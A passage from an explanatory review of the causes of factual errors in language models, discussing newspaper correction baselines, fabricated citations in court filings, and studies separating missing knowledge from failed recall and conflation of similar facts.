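Six of the classes describe what is wrong with the answer, and only "system failures" refers to a cause. The team left that class off the checklist because recognising it takes knowledge of language models. Even this class can cover two different causes. The system once replied that the sentences it had been given didn't state a microphone array's architecture, although the whole purpose of the paper was to explain that architecture. Either the search had missed the relevant sentences, or the model had received them and failed to use them. Better search would fix only the first problem. Martin-Boyle and colleagues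 chose an open system partly so that they could inspect each stage and tell such cases apart, which a closed commercial product would not have allowed.

### Newspaper corrections as a human baseline

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. Iwamoto sorted the corrections, and all three authors then refined the categories together, so this study has no independent test of agreement between sorters either.

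| Group | Category | Count | Printed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word (121) | Named entity | 57 | Washington State | Oregon State |
| | Wrong kanji | 23 | 本田 (Honda) | 本多 (Honda) |
| | Synonym | 18 | sales | operating profit |
| | Antonym | 14 | youth employment rate | youth unemployment rate |
| | Other | 9 | proposed a budget | expected to propose one |
| Number (79) | Numerical value | 29 | 30 million yen | 35 million yen |
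| | Date | 24 | June 2020 | June 2021 |
| | Digit | 15 | 2 tons | 20,000 tons |
| | Unit or period | 11 | per barrel | per gallon |
| Phrase (30) | Phrase-level | 30 | imposed sanctions on Deloitte | criticised KPMG |
| Grammar (4) | Grammatical | 4 | 11th 1st | November 1st |

The wrong-kanji errors have a mechanical cause. Japanese writers usually type a word by its sound, and software converts it into kanji, the characters borrowed from Chinese. Several spellings can share one sound, so a writer who knows that the manager is 本多 may accept 本田 without noticing, which is a slip in Reason's terms. A language model picks written tokens directly, with no conversion step, so if it writes the wrong kanji, the cause is different. Some digit errors may also be mechanical, since dropping the character for "ten thousand" turns 20,000 tons into 2 tons.

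Iwamoto and colleagues then looked for the same categories in false answers from language models. They examined 245 answers from JTruthfulQA, a Japanese test of whether models repeat misconceptions, and 375 numerical answers from HaluEval, a collection of errors that a model produced on request. Wrong kanji, digit errors and unit errors made up about a fifth of the newspaper corrections (49 of 234), but only one of the 620 model answers had any of these errors. The models' wrong numbers mostly had the right number of digits, and their wrong names were often of the right type, such as one former prime minister in place of another.

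HaluEval is in English, so it could not have contained a kanji error, and its errors were produced on request, which weakens the contrast. The newspaper corrections also leave out every error that nobody reported. Still, the kanji category shows that an error's form can sometimes point to its cause, when only one known process readily produces that form. Most of the other categories are less informative. A reporter who prints "Washington" for "Oregon" may have misheard a source, misread a note or never known the right state, and a correction seldom explains which. Swapped names are the largest category in the newspaper and are also common in the models' answers, but that doesn't show that they arise in the same way.

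### False citations in court filings

Courts have produced the largest public record of language models' errors in real use, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases a filing cites. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. The total was 719 in December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026).

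Charlotin distinguishes fabricated material from false quotations and misrepresented rulings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes examples of the last two. In one filing, a litigant attributed a quotation to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that doesn't contain it. In another, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania ruling for a point about defamation that it doesn't address.

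Among the 50 most recent rulings in Charlotin's list on 8 May 2026, 40 involved at least one non-existent case, 12 a false quotation and 15 a misrepresented ruling. These groups overlap, and only six of the 50 involved false quotations or misrepresented rulings but no fabricated material. Invented cases may be the most common error in the list partly because they are the easiest to catch. Anyone with a legal database can find out that a case doesn't exist, but they have to read a ruling to find out that it was misrepresented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public sees only the filers who got caught and whose courts reported it.

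The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident. Liu and colleagues measured one by giving 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and checking more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25 per cent for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The growth in court cases therefore doesn't track the models' error rates. More people may be using AI to draft filings, and courts may be getting better at spotting false citations.

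People also make some of the errors in such filings. While testing software that checks citations, Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation errors in briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. A wrong page number in a recent brief could come from the model or from the lawyer who edited its draft.

Audits can introduce errors of their own. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) checked the reference lists of 50 recent survey papers about language models. The first version of the study reported a fabrication rate of 17 per cent, but this was an artefact of how the software had extracted and classified the references. The corrected rate was about 0.14 per cent. The remaining fabricated references combined parts of real ones into publications that don't exist.

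### One wrong answer, several possible causes

Recombined references look like conflation, in which a model attaches a fact about one thing to another. They could also be fabrication, since a model that writes a likely author, then a likely title and a likely journal will often use real ones. The legal records are ambiguous in the same way. One citation in Liu's experiment gave 995 F.2d 348 for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The model may have mixed up two cases it had encoded, or it may have made up a plausible volume and page that happened to match a real case.

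The best-known invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, comes from the 2023 lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*. A real case has a similar name, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, but UNC Law Library describes it as unrelated. The shared surname and the word "China" could be a sign of conflation or a coincidence.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues has even more possible causes. Asked about "BVI noise", Mixtral expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem". The correct expansion is "Blade Vortex Interaction", which produces much of a helicopter's slapping sound. Mixtral may never have encoded the term (a knowledge gap), or it may have encoded the term but failed to retrieve it (a recall failure). It may also have confused the abbreviation with a more common mathematical phrase (conflation), or supplied an expansion only because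 it was expected to answer (pressure). "Problem" doesn't begin with an I, which suggests that Mixtral defaulted to a familiar phrase, but any of the four causes could have led it to do so.

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. For two possible causes A and B and an observed error e:

P(A | e) / P(B | e) = [P(e | A) / P(e | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is how much more likely A seemed before anyone saw the error. The middle ratio compares how often each cause would produce this particular error. If both would produce it equally often, that ratio is 1 and the error does not change the odds. A thousand such errors would not change them either, unless the causes differed in some feature of the errors they produce.

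Harry Collins, Simon Thorne and colleagues sort failures by cause in a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, which Cardiff Met summarises in *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026). They identify 13 kinds of failure and attribute them to models learning from text instead of growing up in a society that teaches people how to judge evidence and when to admit uncertainty. One result is what they call a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis. That would explain many invented citations, but so would the other causes. Because the same explanation covers 13 kinds of failure, it also gives little help in choosing between remedies for any one of them.

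### Reconstructing an error

Accident investigators face the same difficulty, so they interview the people involved and reconstruct what each person knew and did. Courts sometimes do this for false citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google Gemini to write an outline that contained false citations. Colleagues at two law firms copied the citations into a brief, and nobody checked them. This account shows how the citations reached the court and where a check would have stopped them, but not why any of the tools produced them.

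Asking a model why it made an error is a poor way to find the cause, because its explanation is newly generated text and may not describe the computation behind the error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers responded to doubts about the cases they had cited by submitting copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated and which contained more false citations.

Rerunning the model is more useful. A human witness remembers the first interview, but a model with fixed weights can start from the same state each time if the investigator opens a new conversation. If the error appears in one run out of 20, it depended on the random choice of tokens. An error that appears in all 20 has a more stable cause, such as a falsehood in the training text or a misleading document in the prompt. Investigators can also rephrase the question, or keep the wording and change one condition, such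 as adding a missing passage, removing a hint from the user or allowing the model to decline.

A well-chosen change can help identify the cause of an error because different causes make different results likely. Suppose pressure and conflation seem equally likely to have caused an invented citation. If pressure was the cause, the model might decline 80 per cent of the time once it is allowed to. If the model confused two encoded cases, it might decline only 10 per cent of the time. One refusal would then raise the odds in favour of pressure from 1:1 to 8:1. These percentages are made up, and real ones would have to come from experiments on errors with known causes.

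To rerun an error, researchers need the same model, the full prompt and any documents or search results the model received. Court records rarely contain all of this. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found the AI tool identified in only 34. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of 587 such cases. Even a name like "ChatGPT" covers many models, some of them no longer available. Ezell and colleagues' incident-analysis framework depends on activity logs for much the same reason. Without such logs, researchers who want to know why a model makes errors mostly have to produce new errors under conditions they control.

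## Behavioural tests of missing knowledge and failed recall

Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A language model asked which famous band did so may name the wrong one because it lacks the fact or because it fails to recall it, and the wrong answer looks the same either way. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two causes by asking for the same fact in several ways. This method requires questioning the model, so it can't be used when the only evidence is an error in a court filing.

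### Ten questions about one fact

The team took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and had an AI pipeline write ten questions about each. One fact is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. In one, the model gets the article's text up to Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the other, the same text is followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The passage imitates the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. Four more questions omit the passage. Two of them are "direct" and ask for the bassist, once in the article's words and once conversationally. The other two are "reverse" and ask for the band. The last four questions repeat these four as multiple choice.

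Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, about 4.5 million answers in all. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them. A question's grade is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Let E be the two encoding questions about a fact and Q the four that come without the passage or answer options. The definitions are then:

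- The fact is encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E.
- The fact is known if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

Calderon and colleagues judged encoding only from answers that models gave without thinking, because a model that thinks first might work out the answer from other facts. Combining the two definitions gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts that fit each profile in four of the models.

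| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Not recalled | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge gap | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

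Suppose an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. A model that completes the sentence and answers all four questions without thinking first has direct recall. Another model might complete the sentence and say where Oasis first played, but fail to name the band when asked about the club. If thinking lets it answer, the profile is recall with thinking. If thinking doesn't help, the fact is not recalled. A model that fails everything has a knowledge gap. Oddly, a model may be unable to complete the sentence but, when allowed to think, infer the answer from the facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues use "recall failure" only when a model can complete the sentence but thinking doesn't help it answer, though a wrong answer that thinking would have corrected is also a failure of recall.

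Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent, and with thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, knowledge gaps fell from 85 per cent of facts in the model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 23 per cent in the one with 27 billion, while the share of facts that were encoded but never recalled rose from 13 to 32 per cent. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account for Google's research blog, two of the researchers, Calderon and Yona (2026), conclude that further gains may depend less on larger models and more on better use of what models already store.

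### Could the definitions create the gap?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one question out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four. That difference alone could produce a large gap between the two rates. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each question would "encode" 99 per cent of facts (1 − 0.1²) and "know" 66 per cent (0.9⁴). These figures are not far from GPT-5's 95 and 62 per cent, even though all the questions in this example are equally hard.

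Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller. Looking only at the direct questions, which ask for the same answer as the encoding questions, gives a better idea of its size. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, compared with about 65 per cent for all four questions. Leaving out the reverse questions therefore removes roughly half of the shortfall. The remaining 17 per cent are the clearest recall failures in the study, because GPT-5 produced the answer after reading the passage but then failed at least one plain question with the same answer. They are still more than three times as common as facts GPT-5 had not encoded.

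Another doubt is that a well-informed reader might be able to guess the missing name from the passage, which averages 116 words. The pipeline discarded completions that looked guessable, such as "Iran" after a passage that had just given a place's name in Persian. The main findings also held when the pass mark rose from 0.5 to 0.99, which rules out occasional lucky guesses but not a good guess that the model makes every time. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so fluency alone is clearly not enough to guess the answers. But stronger models are also better at guessing. The published checks don't include facts that became public only after the models were trained, which would be a useful control because any correct answer would have to be a guess.

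Other checks suggest that the measurements are reliable. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the original grader on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 answers. Conversational wording did not significantly affect success in any of 104 comparisons. The researchers also reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models all failed the same question, and removed 43 as badly constructed. Resampling suggested that eight answers per question were enough to estimate the share of passes to within half a percentage point.

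The choice of facts limits the result more than the grading does. The researchers looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would have something to recall. Developers commonly train on Wikipedia, and the opening paragraphs of its articles contain their most prominent claims. The figure of 95 to 98 per cent encoded therefore can't be extended from this set of facts to everything people ask about.

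### Questions asked backwards

Models often fail when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. A common explanation is that training on "A is B" stores a link from A to B but none from B to A.

Twelve of the 13 models in Calderon's study did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions, and nine of the models did better in reverse. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models encode the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

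This seems to go further than the evidence. The answer choices for the reverse question about Bobby Paterson's band are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Once "Love and Money" is in the prompt, a model can use the forward link from the band to its bassist, without a backward link. Friends Again is also easy to rule out, because the question names it. The result does show that the model has encoded the fact but doesn't recall it when asked the open question, which is enough to make the error a recall failure. It doesn't show whether anything is stored in the backward direction.

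The remedy may differ accordingly. If only the forward link exists, a model could still answer a reverse question by listing candidate bands and checking each one, which takes extra text before the answer. Thinking helped most on reverse questions, raising GPT-5's recall by 19 points, compared with 12 on direct ones. This cut the gap between the two from 9 points to 2.

### What thinking recovers

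Turning on thinking can test whether knowledge gaps and recall failures respond differently to the same fix. In the models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. For GPT-5, the rates calculated from the profile figures are 64 and 17 per cent. Thinking should therefore prevent many errors caused by failed recall but few caused by missing knowledge.

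Thinking might have helped in three ways. It could have made the answers more varied, so that one of eight was more likely to be right by luck. It could have let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it could have helped the model reach the stored fact. Variety can't explain the gains in the models trained to think, since they also became more likely to get a question right nearly every time. But Calderon and colleagues only prompted Gemma 3 to reason step by step, and its 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions found a correct answer more often but gave one less consistently. Variety may therefore explain most of their gains.

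Inference is harder to exclude. Each question needs only one fact, so no long deduction is necessary, but a model that has encoded that fact has probably also encoded related facts it could reason from. Calderon and colleagues accept that such reasoning would produce some of the same difference. The comparison group is also small in the strongest models. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, so its recovery rate for that group depends on a few answers.

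### How thinking helps with a simple fact

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while a model thinks. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off, on two sets of 1,000 questions. One set, SimpleQA-Verified, contains realistic questions, 90 per cent of which need only one fact. The other, EntityQuestions, contains questions built from simple templates.

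Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, nearly doubling it in some cases, and the gain was often larger at large k. The researchers take this as evidence that thinking lets models reach answers that are practically out of reach without it. Results at large k need some caution, though, because an answer with a 2 per cent chance on each attempt has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, and a model could have that 2 per cent chance just by guessing when the question asks for a year. The team's controlled experiments on Gemini-2.5-Flash are better evidence.

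In the first experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the original length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. They call this a computational buffer, meaning that each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful.

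One question asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 with long filler, but not with the single sentence.

The second experiment tested whether the content of the thinking matters. The researchers used another prompt to extract the facts the model had mentioned, and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They gave the model the remaining facts with thinking switched off. This worked better than filler of the same length and recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. They call this effect factual priming, after the idea that thinking of one concept helps people recall related ones.

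Their example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. The model answered Jitari Malla without thinking, but with thinking it listed all ten kings and correctly chose Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. When the researchers deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth, the model still gave the right name from the rest of the list. Given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The list works much like the Wikipedia passage in Calderon's encoding test, except that the model writes it itself.

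Filler and relevant facts seem to help in different circumstances. In another experiment in the paper, the model scored 27.9 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions with ordinary thinking. If those figures are comparable, filler alone provides most of the gain when the model answers once. Relevant facts add more when the model has many attempts.

Priming can also lead to wrong answers, because the model may make up the facts it uses. Gekhman and colleagues used a search tool to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of samples whose facts were all correct ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. These differences are probably inflated because hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers,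 but a smaller difference remained between samples for the same question. Keeping only samples with correct facts raised accuracy to 31.3 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and 59.8 per cent on EntityQuestions. However, a system that can check every fact by searching could usually look up the answer directly.

Models may also underuse thinking when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. They concluded that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this. That fits with their training on mathematics and code, where the useful thinking is deduction rather than listing related facts.

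### On the tip of the tongue

Calderon and colleagues compare facts that a model has encoded but needs thinking to recall to words on the tip of a person's tongue. People in this state can often give the word's first letter and reject wrong suggestions. They may find the word by going over related ideas, or when someone supplies its first sound. A common explanation is that the meaning is available but its link to the word's sound is weak. In the related "feeling of knowing", people who can't recall an answer predict that they would recognise it, and they are often right.

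Two later studies gave models the same kind of hint. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models on three sets of English questions, excluding questions with one-token answers because the hint would have been the whole answer. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

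Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked six open models to name words from their definitions, using 1,503 English and 903 Chinese items. They counted a word as a failure only if it never appeared in 21 attempts. When asked for the word meaning the belief that countries should conduct their international relations independently, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. But it picked the correct word, "unilateralism", from four options, whatever their order. It also produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with u, but never when given a wrong letter or no letter. Across all the failures, giving the first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points over a second round of attempts without a hint. In Chinese, giving the first character raised it by 30 points.

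A hint also carries information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had stored the word. The letter u rules out most of the dictionary, and a model could search the remaining words. First letters almost never led the models to produce made-up words, which suggests that a hint helps only if the weights already hold something relevant. But Xia and colleagues say their controls can't distinguish retrieval from a narrower search. Sok and colleagues compared correct and incorrect first tokens that belonged to the same type of answer and had been given equal probability by the model, and found that the models continued the correct ones more confidently. Thinking also fixed most of the errors that the hint fixed, so the two methods seem to identify much the same recall failures.

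Recognition alone is weaker evidence. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition, the models chose the wrong word 28 to 41 per cent of the time. They chose the right word 48 to 61 percentage points more often when it was restored. So some of their apparent recognition comes from choosing the option that fits best.

A model's recall can apparently get worse while its performance on multiple-choice tests holds up. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on one specialised subject cut a model's score on TriviaQA, a set of open questions, from 65 to 44 per cent, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. *Knowing but Not Saying* acknowledges that the tests cover different facts, so this comparison can't show that the model still recognised the answers it had stopped giving.

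Language models report failed recall less reliably than people do. A person with a word on the tip of the tongue notices that something is missing, and the feeling is a fairly good guide to whether they would recognise the word. Qwen2.5-72B kept answering "isolationism" even when it could have reported a tip-of-the-tongue state, and after learning that the answer was wrong, it said that it didn't know the word. Across the models, such reports did not distinguish words they could recognise from words they couldn't, and their stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether they would name a word correctly. People can use the feeling to decide whether to keep searching, but a model's own report is a poor guide to when more thinking would be worth the extra computation.

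The proportions also differ. In a study of people that Xia and colleagues cite, participants shown four options recognised only 33.7 per cent of the general-knowledge answers they had failed to recall, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The models' recognisable failures in English outnumbered the unrecognisable ones by 11 to 1. Finally, a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state knows what a word means but can't find its form. That resembles the search for "unilateralism", but it doesn't fit the Boardwalk question very well. Any large model can produce the word "Oasis", but here the model fails to get from the club to the band.

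### Rarer facts

Researchers have usually blamed errors about obscure facts on a lack of storage. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the evidence for that view, including a 2023 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size.

Calderon and colleagues argue that recall is now a larger problem than missing knowledge. They compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

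In relative terms, rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing from the weights (5.5 against 0.5 per cent), but recall of encoded facts failed only 2.4 times as often (36.7 against 15.4 per cent). Rarity therefore affects both storage and recall, and the figures don't show that it mainly affects recall. They do show that when a strong model gets a fact from a little-read Wikipedia page wrong, the cause is much more likely to be failed recall than missing knowledge.

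This may not hold for facts further from the English-speaking mainstream. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) took 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open models about them in Arabic and English, eight times each. They counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93 per cent of the facts were unknown. Even among the most-viewed tenth of the facts, the share was at least 58 per cent.

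Aijaz and colleagues argue that the knowledge is missing, not just hard to extract, because all eight answers were wrong for 91 to 98 per cent of the unknown facts. That argument is weak by itself, since Qwen2.5-72B missed "unilateralism" 21 times and then produced it after a one-letter hint. The researchers did not try priming the models with passages, so their count is an upper limit on knowledge gaps. Their grading software also tended to reject correct answers, which makes the limit somewhat too high.

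Their results on thinking are more persuasive. Thinking raised the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B knew in Arabic from 6.5 to 9.0 per cent, a net gain of about 3 per cent of the facts it hadn't known. Giving gpt-oss-120B about 20 times as much thinking raised its share from 11.5 to 16.1 per cent. If the models had encoded most of the facts they missed, and thinking worked as well as it did in Calderon's study, the gains should have been many times larger. Thinking may be less effective in these models than in the ones Calderon studied, but the most likely explanation is that most of the errors are real knowledge gaps.

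The two studies can both be right, since Calderon's strongest models were probably much larger and the facts were chosen to be familiar. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for recall failures on rare facts. The study used OLMo 2, whose entire training text is public, and included facts about people and things that the text names exactly once. Measurements inside the models separated right from wrong answers on rare facts more reliably than the models' output did, though the difference shrank in larger models.

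The obvious next step is to run Calderon's encoding test on Aijaz's facts. Each fact comes with the Wikipedia sentence that states it, so the passages would be easy to prepare, and profiling a leading model on Calderon's 2,150 facts cost only about $500. Nobody appears to have run the test on Aijaz's facts yet, or to have published profiles of frontier models newer than Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2.

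## Experiments on mixing up facts

Calderon's profiles depend on whether an answer is right, not on what a wrong answer contains. A wrong answer often contains something that is true of a different subject. For example, a model asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk might name the Stone Roses, linking the club to the wrong Manchester band. This error is a conflation, and it is also a recall failure if the model has encoded the right answer.

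When facts get mixed up, memory researchers would suspect interference, in which one memory gets in the way of a similar one. They can test for it by removing the competing memory. If the right answer comes back, the competing memory was at least part of the cause. With language models, researchers can run this test by changing the training text or the prompt.

### Common facts that hide rare ones

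Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. DeepSeek-V3 credited the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" partly to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its context.

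To rule out false training text as the cause, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens. They illustrate the design with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Both phrases share "Happy", and the second word determines the third. A model that completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" has let the common phrase overshadow the rare one. The error rate is relative to how well the model knows the common phrase:

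R = P(Year | Happy Groundhog) / P(Year | Happy New)

If the model wrote "Year" 95 per cent of the time after "Happy New" and 38 per cent after "Happy Groundhog", R would be 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues then varied three quantities one at a time. Popularity P is the number of common statements for each rare one. Relative length L is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words. By their count, the North Korea question has six shared tokens and one distinguishing token ("singer"), so L is 7. Size S is the number of parameters. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

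R(P) = α log(P / P₀), R(L) = β log(L / L₀), R(S) = γ log(S / S₀)

The Greek letters and the values with a zero are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, raising the number of common statements per rare one from 5 to 10 increases the error rate as much as raising it from 50 to 100. The fitted curves also predicted error rates in models fine-tuned (trained further) on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8 per cent.

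This is good evidence that competition can cause errors, since changing P changed only the balance of the training text. The formulas can't hold everywhere, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate can't exceed 100%. Random tokens are also neither true nor false, so the pretraining experiments show that consistent text is not enough to prevent the errors.

The proposed fix, CoDA, works while the model is answering. It removes words from the question one at a time to find one that the model is neglecting. It then scores each possible next token y by comparing the full question X with the question X′ that lacks the neglected word:

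score(y) = log P(y | X) − log P(y | X′)

In another of the paper's examples, the model Qwen was asked about a famous African machine-learning researcher and answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose Bengio has a probability of 0.40 without the word "African" and 0.30 with it, while a researcher from Africa has 0.005 without it and 0.05 with it. Including "African" lowers Bengio's probability by a quarter and raises the other researcher's tenfold, so CoDA chooses the other researcher.

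CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 41 to 65 per cent on the first part of the team's own overshadowing test and from 21 to 47 per cent on the second. The gains for Mistral-7B were similar. Prompting these small, older models to reason step by step, a more general fix, slightly lowered their accuracy on the first part. CoDA became less effective as P and L rose. It can only strengthen an association the model already has, so it wouldn't help a model that had never encoded an African researcher.

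### Training and the neglected word

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked the same effect during training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Overshadowing often rose to nearly 100 per cent early on and eventually fell to zero. Their explanation is that training first concentrates on common statements because they account for most of the error. Once the model has learned those, rare statements make up more of the remaining error, so training shifts towards them.

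Larger models began to overshadow rare statements earlier but also recovered faster, which complicates the law's claim about size. Whether a larger model makes more of these errors may therefore depend on when training stops. Huang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in full-sized language models because their training text is too vast and varied for every rare fact to get enough attention.

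They also looked for the parts of the model involved. Language models contain many small components called attention heads, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the current step. The components that matter most for the answer form a circuit. As overshadowing increased, some heads that focused on the distinguishing word dropped out of the circuit, and such heads appeared in it as overshadowing decreased. In the paper's detailed example, the correct answer overtook the common one at the layer containing one of these heads.

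That pattern is a correlation, but Huang and colleagues also tried an intervention. They stripped a 410-million-parameter model down to the connections that best separated the two statements, and the stripped-down model gave the right answer. They showed this only on selected examples and don't report how often it works.

### Known facts and the wrong scientist

Newer models make a similar error even with people they have learned a lot about. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. In their example, the description fits both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, but the added fact that the physicist did not formulate special relativity rules out Einstein. They also asked about the deciding fact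 separately for each scientist, and repeated the main question with both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model | Thinking | Errors with names only (%) | Share of these errors with both facts known (%) | Errors with profiles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9 | 60.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2 | 36.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2 | 55.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6 | 45.3 | 0 |
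| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5 | 78.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1 | 80.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8 | 57.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3 | 53.0 | 0 |

In most settings, the models had answered both separate questions correctly in more than half of the cases they got wrong. They had answered neither correctly in at most 5.5 per cent of these cases. The errors almost disappeared when the profiles were added, even though the wording stayed the same, so trouble with the word "not" can't be the whole explanation. Gemini's low rates should be read with some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

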